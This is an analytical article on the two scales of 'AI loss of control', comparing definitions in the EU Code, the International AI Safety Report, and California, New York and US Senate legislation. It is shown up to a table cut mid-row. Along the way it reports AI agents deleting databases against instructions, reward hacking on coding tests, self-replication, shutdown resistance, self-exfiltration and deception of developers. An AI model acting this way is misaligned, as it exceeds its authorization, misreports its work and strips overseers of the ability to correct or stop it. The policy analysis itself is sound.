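# Incident-Scale and Civilizational-Scale Meanings of AI Loss of Control

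## Two meanings of one term

"Loss of control" over artificial intelligence means roughly that people can no longer direct, correct or stop what AI systems do. Researchers, companies and lawmakers use the phrase for events of very different sizes.

A software company assigns an AI agent to tidy a file store. (An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools, such as running code or using websites, with limited supervision.) The company tells the agent to leave the customer archive alone, but it deletes part of the archive. An engineer notices, withdraws the agent's access and switches it off within the hour. The company spends a week restoring what it can.

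In the other case, AI systems now run the economy and the security services of every large country. They pursue aims that few people would endorse. No government, company or public can correct them, because the officials who would give the order depend on the same systems to carry it out. Several attempts to replace them have failed, and nobody expects another attempt to succeed.

Current usage applies "loss of control" to both incidents and civilizational-scale outcomes. In *Signals in the Noise*, a paper on detecting uncontrolled AI from public sources, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) compare a chatbot that bypasses a guardrail (a restriction on what it may do or produce) with a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown and gathers resources worldwide. They write that both are technically loss of control, but that they call for different detection and a different response from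 government. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Eurasia Review about military systems, makes the same complaint and distinguishes between an incorrect recommendation, an unauthorized action, a failed intervention and a system that nobody can bring back.

The deleted archive is an *incident-scale* loss of control, in which one or more AI systems act outside what their operators intended or authorized, with effects that are local and can be ended. The world of uncorrectable systems is a *civilizational-scale* loss of control, in which AI causes a lasting loss of humanity's collective ability to direct or correct its future.

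### Four points of difference

The two meanings differ in what is lost. The company lost control of one program but kept nearly everything else, including the ability to decide what it wanted from its file store and the ability to get it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) base their account of control on those two abilities. They define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising. They object that other writers blur losing control of an AI system with losing the ability to shape the world, and that much of the literature implies the first leads to the second without always making clear how. In the second invented case, people have lost the ability to shape the world, and their trouble with any particular machine is only part of that loss.

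Chin and colleagues treat control as relative to a holder and a level, so one party may be in control of a situation in which another has lost it, and a loss at a low level need not cause one higher up. The engineer lost control of a task for an hour, her employer lost less control, and the courts that could fine her employer lost none. If humanity as a whole lost control, no higher party would be left to step in.

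The third difference is severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses severity as one of two axes for sorting scenarios. The archive incident affects one firm's customers, while the other case affects everyone alive and everyone born afterwards.

The two meanings also differ in recoverability, which is whether, and how easily, people can regain control after losing it. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) sorts scenarios by whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". The paper covers only catastrophes, and the engineer's hour-long incident would not be serious enough to count even as "extremely costly".

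Persistence, the other axis that Stix and colleagues use, is closely related to recoverability and easy to confuse with it. It is how hard people find it to stop the system and the harm it has set going. Stix and colleagues divide this into preventing the system from taking further unintended actions and interrupting the harmful process it has already started. Repairing the damage is separate, and they compare the interruption to halting a row of falling dominoes partway, which leaves the fallen ones down.

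### Why the four points can come apart

The invented cases differ on every point by design. Real events may differ on only some points, and most of the confusion about cases in the middle of the range comes from assuming that a score on one point predicts the scores on the others.

Suppose the company kept no backup. The event is still small, and the engineer has still regained full control of her systems, but the files are permanently lost. The Eurasia Review piece describes the general problem in terms of deadlines, since successfully cancelling an operation restores nothing if the irreversible step has already happened. Or suppose that, before the engineer reached it, the agent had copied itself to rented servers under a dozen false names, where the copies do no harm beyond running up bills. Severity would be low, but persistence might be very high because somebody would have to find every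 copy.

An event can also kill a great many people without being a civilizational-scale loss of control, if the loss is temporary. For the gravest incidents that he thinks people could still manage, Gruetzemacher considers shutting down power and production, with the authorities accepting catastrophic collateral damage to avert something worse. If this succeeded, the death toll might still be far higher than most readers associate with the word "incident", but people would again be deciding what happened next.

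Chin and colleagues point out that disruption can also be enough for a loss of control, even if no AI system takes control. Their examples include courts that receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can sort through, and research journals similarly overwhelmed by submissions. Such a court can no longer decide cases reliably, although the judges keep their authority and the software that generated the evidence may have done exactly what its users asked.

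Permanent loss of control and existential catastrophe are the hardest pair of terms to keep apart. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. Stix and colleagues use the term to mark the point at which humanity loses control over its future in an absolute sense. Gruetzemacher separates the two, writing in a footnote that scenarios in which people can never regain control will vary in severity and will not always end in extinction or catastrophe, though he expects the results to be disappointing at best and locked in indefinitely. His version seems safer for definitions, because people who agree on every fact can still disagree, based on their values, about whether a comfortable humanity that no longer controls its future has lost its prospects. An existential catastrophe could also happen without AI, for example through an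 asteroid impact.

The two meanings do not cover every case. An AI failure that kills a great many people but that governments eventually stop is too large to be local and too temporary to be civilizational. Stix and colleagues give such events their own degree on a three-degree scale.

### How the term travelled

The fear of a civilizational loss of control is much older than AI agents. Gruetzemacher traces it more than 150 years, to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In 1951 Alan Turing told a learned society in Manchester that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave one modern statement of the problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). His *If We Succeed* (2022) again argues that intelligence gives humans power over the world and other species, that humans are going to build systems more intelligent than themselves,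 and that they will then have to keep power permanently over things more powerful than they are.

What makes this dangerous, in Russell's account, is misalignment, a system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend. He does not suppose that machines will wake up with purposes of their own. Developers put the goals in, as fixed objectives, and developers cannot specify human preferences completely and correctly. A highly capable machine that pursues a slightly wrong objective will take steps in advance to make sure of reaching it, and people who try to correct the machine are among the obstacles. (Misalignment is one cause of loss of control and should not be treated as another name for it. Stix and colleagues allow for plain malfunctions as well, and expect those to go on occurring even if somebody solved alignment.)

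In this view, control is a threshold. Bollinger and colleagues, citing Russell's book, summarize the early literature as holding that a sufficiently capable system either stays under human control or does not, and that if it does not, humanity faces an existential risk. A small loss of control, or one corrected the same day, hardly fits this view.

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 March 2023, brought the idea to a wide public. It called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Its questions included "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" Less than two years later, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an official review of the science for policymakers, reserved the term "loss of control" for scenarios with "no clear path to regaining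 control". Stix and colleagues record that by the end of 2025 the term had also entered a Californian statute, a US Senate bill and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

The meaning of "loss of control" widened over time. This may be partly because rule-writers need something that a company can look for in a product it sells today, and partly because engineers already used the term for smaller events. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses a method of accident analysis in which control is lost whenever a system operates outside its safety constraints, whatever the consequences. Stix and colleagues found that other industries use the phrase just as loosely, for a car that swings off its driver's intended path, an aircraft that leaves its flight path and a mislaid radioactive source.

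By the mid-2020s, researchers were using "loss of control" to describe a misaligned superintelligence breaking out of a laboratory, society's slowly growing dependence on AI, and faults in systems already at work. Barrett and colleagues list all three as current uses. Bollinger and colleagues apply the vocabulary to a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that took on a routine bug fix in December 2025 and deleted a production environment to rebuild it. That incident is much closer in scale to the invented company with its archive than to anything Russell had in mind.

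### Equivocation

A word with two meanings does no harm while everybody knows which one is in play. The trouble is equivocation, the use of one word in two senses within one argument. A crude example takes two lines:

> Last month a company lost control of its AI. Loss of control of AI is the end of human self-government, so human self-government ended last month.

Even careful writers can shift between the two meanings of "loss of control." Bollinger and colleagues warn readers that the term is broad. They count a chatbot's evasion of a guardrail as technically a loss-of-control event, and they cite a "Loss of Control Observatory" that has documented hundreds of real-world incidents. Yet they also write that nobody could validate their detection framework against real-world incidents, because none have been confirmed. That last statement is consistent with the others only if it refers to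 something much larger than a chatbot evading a guardrail.

Using one term for both meanings causes problems in three areas, the first of which is risk estimates. A survey might ask a hundred specialists for the probability of AI loss of control by 2035. If fifty of them think of agents that delete files and answer 98 percent, while the other fifty think of humanity losing control of its future and answer 4 percent, the mean is 51 percent, which does not estimate the probability of either event. The spread would look like a sharp disagreement about how dangerous AI is, but all hundred might give the same answers if the survey asked about each meaning separately.

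Incident reporting has a different problem, because a duty to report needs a threshold that a company can recognize when an incident happens. If a statute obliges developers to report "loss of control" and they read the phrase in its civilizational sense, they will not report anything until it is too late for a report to help. If they read it in its incident-scale sense and the statute sets no minimum severity, the duty could cover every case of a chatbot evading a filter. Stix and colleagues worry about the second outcome, because people who raise the alarm over events that fall short of actual loss of control "cry wolf" and lead the public to regard loss of control itself as remote and speculative.

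Finally, people confuse the two meanings when they draw conclusions about catastrophe from present failures, and they do so in both directions. One writer lists recent incidents under the heading "loss of control", implying that the civilizational kind has begun. Another observes that engineers ended every one of those incidents within days, and concludes that people can keep control of AI. Both rely on the shared name instead of showing how the incidents bear on the larger risk. An argument from small failures to large ones can be good, but it has to state what connects them. It might claim, for instance, that the training fault that leads an agent to ignore an instruction will persist in far more capable systems, and that the means of stopping those systems will not have improved to match. Evidence can count for or against these claims. The engineer's quick success with the off switch is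 only weak evidence, because it involved one agent at a company that could manage without it for a week.

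## The EU Code of Practice and the International AI Safety Report

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the *International AI Safety Report* each define loss of control in terms that a large and mixed group of people agreed on. (General-purpose AI means models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT.) Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, call these the two most consensus-based definitions and found that they differ in which events they cover.

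In its safety and security chapter, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as risks that arise through "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible sources of these risks, including misalignment, deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to changes in its goals.

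The 2025 edition of the Report, which Stix and colleagues quote, describes scenarios in which at least one general-purpose AI system has "come to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), changes the ending, so that the systems "operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible".

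### What changed in 2026

The 2025 wording, "no clear path", depends on what people can see at the time, whereas the 2026 wording, "extremely costly or impossible", depends on what recovery would take. Suppose a government knows exactly how to stop a system, but the only way is to cut off a continent's electricity for a month. The 2026 wording covers this case, but the 2025 wording arguably doesn't, because the path is clear. Or suppose engineers spend two days with no idea how to stop an agent, and then someone finds an old password that stops it. The 2025 wording might have applied during those two days, but the 2026 wording never did, because recovery turned out to be easy.

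A few months before the 2026 edition came out, Stix and colleagues noted that the 2025 definition left unclear whether it covered cases where recovery was extremely difficult and costly but still possible. The new wording covers these cases, so the Report's category includes disasters that people eventually reverse as well as civilizational-scale loss of control.

The 2026 edition is also more explicit about what stays out. *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the scenarios "hypothesised" and separates them from current cases of AI behaving in unintended ways. A loss of control in its sense would need systems with substantially greater capabilities, which they would have to use in sophisticated ways to undermine oversight. (A footnote sets aside "passive" scenarios, in which people come to rely on AI too much.)

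### The definitions clause by clause

The Code refers to "humans" losing the ability to direct a model, so its wording might cover a case where one user loses that ability and others keep it. Under the Report's definition, the system must be outside the control of "anyone", including the user, the developer, the company that owns the servers and every government. The definition does not apply if any of them can still shut the system down, or if the model has been stolen and obeys the thief.

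The word "reliably" makes the Code's definition of loss of control easy to meet. People probably cannot reliably direct a model that follows instructions 99 times out of 100, at least for work where one failure in 100 matters. Samwald and colleagues do not specify a rate in the definition. The word also makes single events hard to classify, because reliability depends on many attempts and one act of disobedience is little evidence about the others.

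The word "losing" raises a smaller difficulty, since people can lose only an ability they had. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no available technique can yet ensure the high reliability that critical uses require. On a strict reading, a user whose model misbehaves might therefore have only discovered a limit on human control that was always there. This is very unlikely to be the Code's intended meaning, because it would exclude defects that a safety assessment should find.

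The "or" in the Code's list of three abilities can be read in two ways. Stix and colleagues treat the abilities as alternatives, so that people who cannot reliably direct a model have lost control of it even if they can still shut it down. But "or" can also mean that all three are lost, just as a patient who has lost the ability to read, write or speak can do none of them. On that reading, the Code describes a model that nobody can steer, alter or switch off. This would bring it much closer to the Report, so a good deal of the difference between the two documents depends on how "or" is read. The first reading seems better for a document about testing, because a company would want to know about a model that it cannot switch off, even if that model otherwise follows instructions well.

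The Report's "and" clearly requires both conditions. The system must be outside everyone's control, and recovery must be extremely costly or impossible. The second condition sets the scale by excluding any case that an engineer can end in a few hours.

The 2026 definition refers to the difficulty of recovery but does not mention how many people suffer. Gruetzemacher adopts it for his work on incident management because he thinks it limits the subject to catastrophic and existential risks, but the wording does not quite guarantee that. The agent that copied itself to rented servers would satisfy the definition if nobody could ever find all the copies. This worry is no longer purely hypothetical. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) points to existing agents that earn money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep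 themselves running, and reports credible fears that some AI systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace".

The Report also leaves "control" undefined. Chin and colleagues find the same problem in much of the literature, which often does not explain what people lose when they lose control. The Code comes closer to defining it by naming three abilities that a tester can check. The two definitions could be combined, so that loss of control means that nobody can reliably direct, modify or shut down the system, and that regaining those abilities would be extremely costly or impossible.

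### Two real events

Apollo's comparison uses two examples. In the first, a model cheats on a test. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe a documented case in which an AI system looked for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Stix and colleagues argue that a user in this position cannot reliably direct the system to do the task, so the Code's definition arguably covers the event. The Report's definition does not, since the tester can throw away the result and run something else. *International AI Safety Report 2026* does discuss reward hacking in its section on loss of control, but as a reason testing might miss dangerous capabilities. The section treats the cheating as evidence about a future risk rather than an instance of that risk.

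In the second example, which happened outside the laboratory, a coding agent deleted an entire production database (the live data that a running service depends on) in 2025, despite explicit instructions not to make any changes. This incident is separate from the December 2025 deletion at Amazon's cloud business.

On the wording alone, the data loss incident fits the Code better than the cheating does, because the agent acted against a clear instruction and caused real damage. Stix and colleagues say that the Code's definition would cover the incident but the Report's would not, even on its broadest interpretation, because regaining control was simple. They are right about the Report, and its 2026 wording strengthens the point. The Report's condition does not depend on whether anyone could restore the data.

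The case for the Code is less certain. Stix and colleagues hedge it with "arguably" and "one could argue", and they considered only the one-sentence definition, which is part of a legal scheme with its own approach to scale.

### The reply from systemic risk

In the Code, loss of control is one of four "specified systemic risks" that signatories must always assess. The other three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, large-scale cyber-attacks, and harmful manipulation. Article 3(65) of the AI Act, the EU law that the Code helps companies comply with, defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale across the value chain (the businesses that build on, sell and use a model). The impact must come from the models' reach or from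 actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

Wiping one database does none of this. A company could fairly answer Apollo that an event this small cannot be a loss of control under the Code, because the Code is entirely about systemic risks, which are large by definition.

Other parts of the Code support the company. In the recitals, by Samwald and colleagues, signatories agree to interpret any ambiguity in the list of risks in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. The glossary restricts "model" to general-purpose models with systemic risk, so an agent running on a smaller model would fall outside the Code regardless of what it deleted. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, the chairs who led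 the drafting say they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet these obligations.

The neighbouring entries give Apollo's reading some support because they specify scale. The entry on cyber offence is about "large-scale" attacks, and the one on manipulation is about large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The entry on loss of control has no such words, so one could infer that the drafters deliberately left out a threshold. The instruction on how to settle doubts probably defeats this argument, but the omission explains why a careful reader of the one sentence would reach Apollo's conclusion.

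The reply goes too far if it makes small events irrelevant. The Code is about risks, and a risk is different from an event. Imagine that a new version of a popular coding model ignores an instruction to leave data alone in one session out of a thousand, and that businesses run two million sessions a day. That makes 2,000 failures a day. Each is small, yet the defect sits in a single model and reaches everyone who builds on it, which is just what the Act means by a risk that can spread across the value chain. The first wiped database would be evidence of that systemic risk. The Code allows for such evidence: Samwald and colleagues list misalignment with human intent and lack of reliability among the possible sources of systemic risk, and tell signatories to take account of serious incidents and near misses when identifying risks. (The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents are a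 separate matter.)

Suppose the provider withdraws the faulty version after three days and every customer's agents go back to normal. Under the Report, this episode would not count as loss of control, but under the Code it could still have been a systemic risk from loss of control. The Code lists "difficult or impossible to reverse" as a contributing characteristic of systemic risks, while significant impact and the ability to spread are among the essential ones.

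The Code requires a large effect but not a lasting one, while the Report requires a loss that is very hard to undo. Apollo's comparison is correct about that difference but somewhat misleading about the size of events, because the Code does not count every disobedient agent as a loss of control. In Apollo's later summary, Stix and colleagues take a similar view, writing that readers need not take the leading policy references to loss of control to cover every minor deviation, or to cover only extinction.

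### Singapore, Shanghai and RAND

Three other definitions fit on the same range, and Stix and colleagues quote all of them. The definition in the original Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, is nearly identical to the one in that year's Report. It includes "no clear path to regaining control", but it refers to "advanced AI systems such as AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, so the phrase placed the whole subject in the future, at least in 2025.

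Experts from universities, AI companies and independent organizations signed the Shanghai statement at the 2025 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Its definition begins like the Report's, with general-purpose systems outside anyone's control, but ends with "posing catastrophic and existential risks". The statement therefore sets a condition on harm, whereas the Report sets one on recovering control. The self-copying agent that only runs up bills would meet the Report's definition but not the statement's. A system that threatened a catastrophe but had an expensive, well-understood off switch would probably meet the statement's definition until someone used the switch.

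A report on emergency preparedness by RAND, an American research institute, has the loosest wording of the three. In its definition, loss of control occurs when people's oversight of an autonomous, general-purpose AI "fails to adequately constrain" it, with results that are unintended and "potentially catastrophic". "Adequately" plays much the same role as "reliably" does in the Code. The definition's scope depends on the meaning of "potentially". Few database deletions qualify if it means that the event itself could have become a catastrophe, but nearly all do if it means that this kind of failure could be catastrophic in another setting.

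The table runs roughly from the broadest wording to the narrowest, although the last four differ in kind more than in breadth.

| Definition | What people have lost | Further condition | Covers the wiped database? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, the sentence alone | Ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | None | Arguably yes |
| RAND | Oversight that adequately constrains the AI | Unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences | Depends on "potentially" |
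| Code, read with the AI Act | As in the sentence alone | Significant impact that can spread at scale | No, but it may be evidence of the risk |
| Report, 2026 | Anyone's control | Recovery extremely costly or impossible | No |
| Report, 2025 | Anyone's control | No clear path to recovery | No |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Human control of advanced AI such as AGI | No clear path to recovery | No |
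| Shanghai statement, 2025 | Anyone's control | Catastrophic and existential risks | No |

All of these definitions, including the narrow ones, are about control over AI systems. None of them mentions humanity's ability to direct its own future, which a civilizational-scale loss takes away.

### What each document is for

The documents' different purposes explain these differences much better than a split between rival camps, one worried about present products and the other about superintelligence. Rival camps are an unlikely explanation because the documents have leaders in common. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the Report, chaired one of the Code's working groups and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus.

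The Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, when nothing has yet gone wrong. A company can test how often a model obeys a shutdown command, but it can't test for "no clear path to regaining control". Such tests naturally focus on the product, and a European Commission press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, uses the phrase "loss of control over the model". A broad definition suits this purpose. It may lead a company to spend time investigating a minor fault, but a narrow definition might let the company skip the test altogether.

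The Report has a different purpose from the Code. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned the series, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). It summarizes scientific evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes on its page introducing the edition. A summary of evidence needs categories that do not overlap, and the Report covers agents that fail at their tasks in a separate section on reliability. The wiped database fits there, so the Report can define loss of control narrowly. The Code's list of four risks has no entry for unreliable agents, so anyone classifying the database incident under the Code will try loss of control first.

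The Singapore Consensus is a guide to what researchers should study, and the 2026 edition explicitly states that it is not a policy document. A narrow idea of loss of control, combined with a broad view of what could lead to it, suits that purpose. Bengio and colleagues include among these routes both deliberate human decisions to release highly autonomous systems and gradual changes in who holds influence. They write that tests of whether models copy themselves or resist shutdown give early evidence about component capabilities but do not show that current systems can cause "full loss of control".

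Purpose does the least to settle the choice of definition in emergency planning. RAND chose a broad definition, which seems right for the first hours of an event, when nobody knows how bad it will get. Gruetzemacher, writing about responding to the same sort of event, wanted the narrow one so that catastrophes would get the urgency they need. His choice has a practical weakness, because responders find out whether recovery is extremely costly or impossible mostly by attempting it. A plan that takes effect only once they know would start late.

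The mismatch between definitions already affects how readers should interpret published findings. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) start from the Code's listing of loss of control as a systemic risk. They define it as a state in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, which is about as broad as the Code's own wording. Their assessment, however, covers only systems that seek power and resist correction, and they acknowledge that other kinds of loss of control remain possible under their definition. After rating 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-replication, they judge loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence and not a probability. This grade applies only to the power-seeking scenario,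 not to loss of control in the Code's broader sense, which on Apollo's reading had already occurred in 2025, when a database was wiped.

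## Loss of control in incident-reporting laws

A duty to report leaves less room for a broad reading of loss of control than a test before release does, because the developer has to decide, often within days, whether a particular event counts, and a wrong decision may break the law. California and New York have passed laws that put this duty on developers of the most advanced models, and the EU's Code contains a similar commitment. A US Senate bill defines loss of control at much greater length than any of these but does not require anyone to report it.

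### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report every "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The statute, in the copy held by an archive of AI legislation as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

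- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury (weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and exfiltration means moving them out of the developer's systems);
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury";
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, under conditions described below.

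SB 53 does not define "loss of control", so whether an incident qualifies depends mostly on the injury condition. A developer may be unsure whether an agent's disobedience amounts to loss of control, but it can usually find out whether the agent injured anyone. A minor injury to one person meets the condition.

The second item depends on the definition of "catastrophic risk", which sets much higher thresholds. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion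 or theft if a human committed it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute therefore uses "loss of control" at two scales. The legislature's opening findings list it with biological attacks and AI-enabled hacking as a source of catastrophic risk, while an incident that causes an injury as minor as a broken finger could be reportable. Even the larger scale is far below the civilizational one, since an event that kills 51 people, comparable to the crash of a small airliner, could qualify. Neither definition depends on whether people can regain control.

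SB 53's text also doesn't settle whether many related losses count as a "single incident." Suppose a faulty coding model destroys $2 million worth of data at each of 600 firms. The losses total $1.2 billion, and SB 53 counts intangible property, but the developer could argue that these were 600 incidents, each far below the threshold. A prosecutor might answer that releasing the faulty model was the single incident.

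Only the deception item requires no actual harm, but it has three conditions. The model must deceive its developer, so lying to a customer does not count. It must do so outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Without this exemption, every safety test that provoked a model into deceiving its testers would create a legal duty to report. Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". This condition is much harder to apply than the injury condition because the developer has to judge what the episode implies about the risk of a future disaster.

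A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office must produce a yearly summary of anonymized, aggregated information for the Legislature and the Governor.

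The duty to report falls on the company that developed the model, not on a firm that only runs an agent built on it. The firm can still report an incident through the portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, which accepts confidential reports from members of the public. Under the statute, the Office must review developers' reports but only "may" review reports from the public.

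### New York's RAISE Act

The earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act had a wider list of incidents. According to the National Law Review's summary, it included the theft or "escape of model weights", critical failures of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorized use of a frontier model, all described without mention of injury.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the amendment brought the law closer to California's and aligned some key definitions. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) summarizes the deception item, which matches California's almost word for word, as does the 24-hour reporting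 duty for imminent danger.

The laws differ mainly in their reporting deadlines, which are 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. When Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) described the 72-hour duty as also applying when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. This matters especially for loss of control, because a developer may spend weeks establishing what its model did, and California's rule lets it wait until it has discovered an incident.

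The reporting duty applies to frontier developers regardless of revenue, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but only for models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Universities are exempt. A report must give the date, a short plain description and the reasons the incident qualifies. IRMI, an insurance publisher, notes that it must also state whether the developer was using the model internally. This could be useful because a developer may lose control of a model months before customers see it.

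New York ended up requiring faster reports of fewer kinds of event. This looks like a bad trade for civilizational risk, because twelve extra days of warning help little if the escape of a model's weights, on its own, no longer has to be reported.

### The EU Code's categories

Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Code, by Samwald and colleagues, sets out when signatories should send a first report, depending on what their model's involvement led to:

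- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration or self-exfiltration of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

The period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

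None of these categories is called "loss of control", although the Code requires signatories to assess loss of control as a systemic risk. The closest is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems. It must be reported even if no one is harmed, and its deadline is shorter than the one for a death, probably because copied weights can spread while the company is still investigating, whereas reporting a death sooner cannot undo it.

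Serious incidents can also develop without any single system failing badly. Article 73 of the AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for AI systems used in high-risk settings such as critical infrastructure. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticizes the European Commission's draft guidelines on Article 73 for assuming that an incident is a single occurrence caused by a single system. It cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other and raised prices without explicit coordination, and the 2010 "Flash Crash", when automated traders wiped out nearly a trillion dollars in minutes. It also objects that the draft gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report. California's portal gives them one, but the "single incident" wording in SB 53 has much the same weakness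 as the draft's assumption about incidents.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, took the opposite approach to definition. Their bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system does any of seven things:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
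- deviates from rules set by its designers or operators;
- alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorization;
- operates beyond its intended scope;
- pursues goals other than the intended ones;
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
- "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

Read literally, the bill puts an agent that writes a 600-word summary when its user asked for 500 in the same category as a system that defeats every attempt to shut it down, because both behave contrary to their instructions.

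A lawyer could argue for a narrower reading because the last item begins with "otherwise". On this reading, the first six items are examples of unpredictable behaviour that is harmful to humanity, so the final phrase limits all of them. The grammar counts against this reading, since each item is complete and "or" joins the last to the rest. But the literal reading has such odd results that a court or agency might prefer the narrower one.

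The bill's main purpose is testing. Developers of models above the same 10²⁶ threshold would have to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy or face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The programme would gather data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss-of-control scenarios, "scheming behavior" (deceiving designers or operators) and attempts at either. The bill sets no general duty to report incidents in the field and no deadline for doing so, although the Department could demand information from a developer.

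The wide definition would therefore not flood any office with reports, but it would make the test results easy to misread. Suppose the Department's testers find a 99 percent likelihood of an adverse incident in a year of ordinary use, nearly all of it from ignored instructions. The same programme has to help Congress determine whether AI might escape human control or pose existential threats to humanity. A senator who saw the 99 percent figure beside a paragraph on extinction could easily assume the two were related. The testers could prevent this by giving a separate figure for each of the seven items, which the bill allows but does not require.

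Some supporters value the bill mainly because it bears on the larger danger. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, welcomed the bill as an exciting step towards preventing catastrophic and existential risks. The testing programme may deserve this praise, but the definition does little to identify those risks.

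The bill has not become law. Hawley introduced it on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) still listed that referral as the latest action. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Hawley has since turned to making companies and users liable for harm done by agents they design or deploy recklessly, which MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports he proposed on 30 September 2026. He also said that he did not know whether AI was an existential threat.

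### Three events under four texts

Three hypothetical events show how much the texts differ. In the first, an agent deletes a firm's records against instructions, and nobody is hurt. In the second, an agent running warehouse equipment ignores a stop command, and the equipment breaks a worker's wrist. In the third, a model copies itself to servers its developer cannot reach, and the copy has done no harm yet. The table assumes every text covers the model and its developer.

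| Event | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Deleted records, no injury | No report, unless damage exceeds $1 billion | No report, on the same reasoning | Report within 15 days only if the loss is serious harm to property | Loss-of-control scenario; no duty to report |
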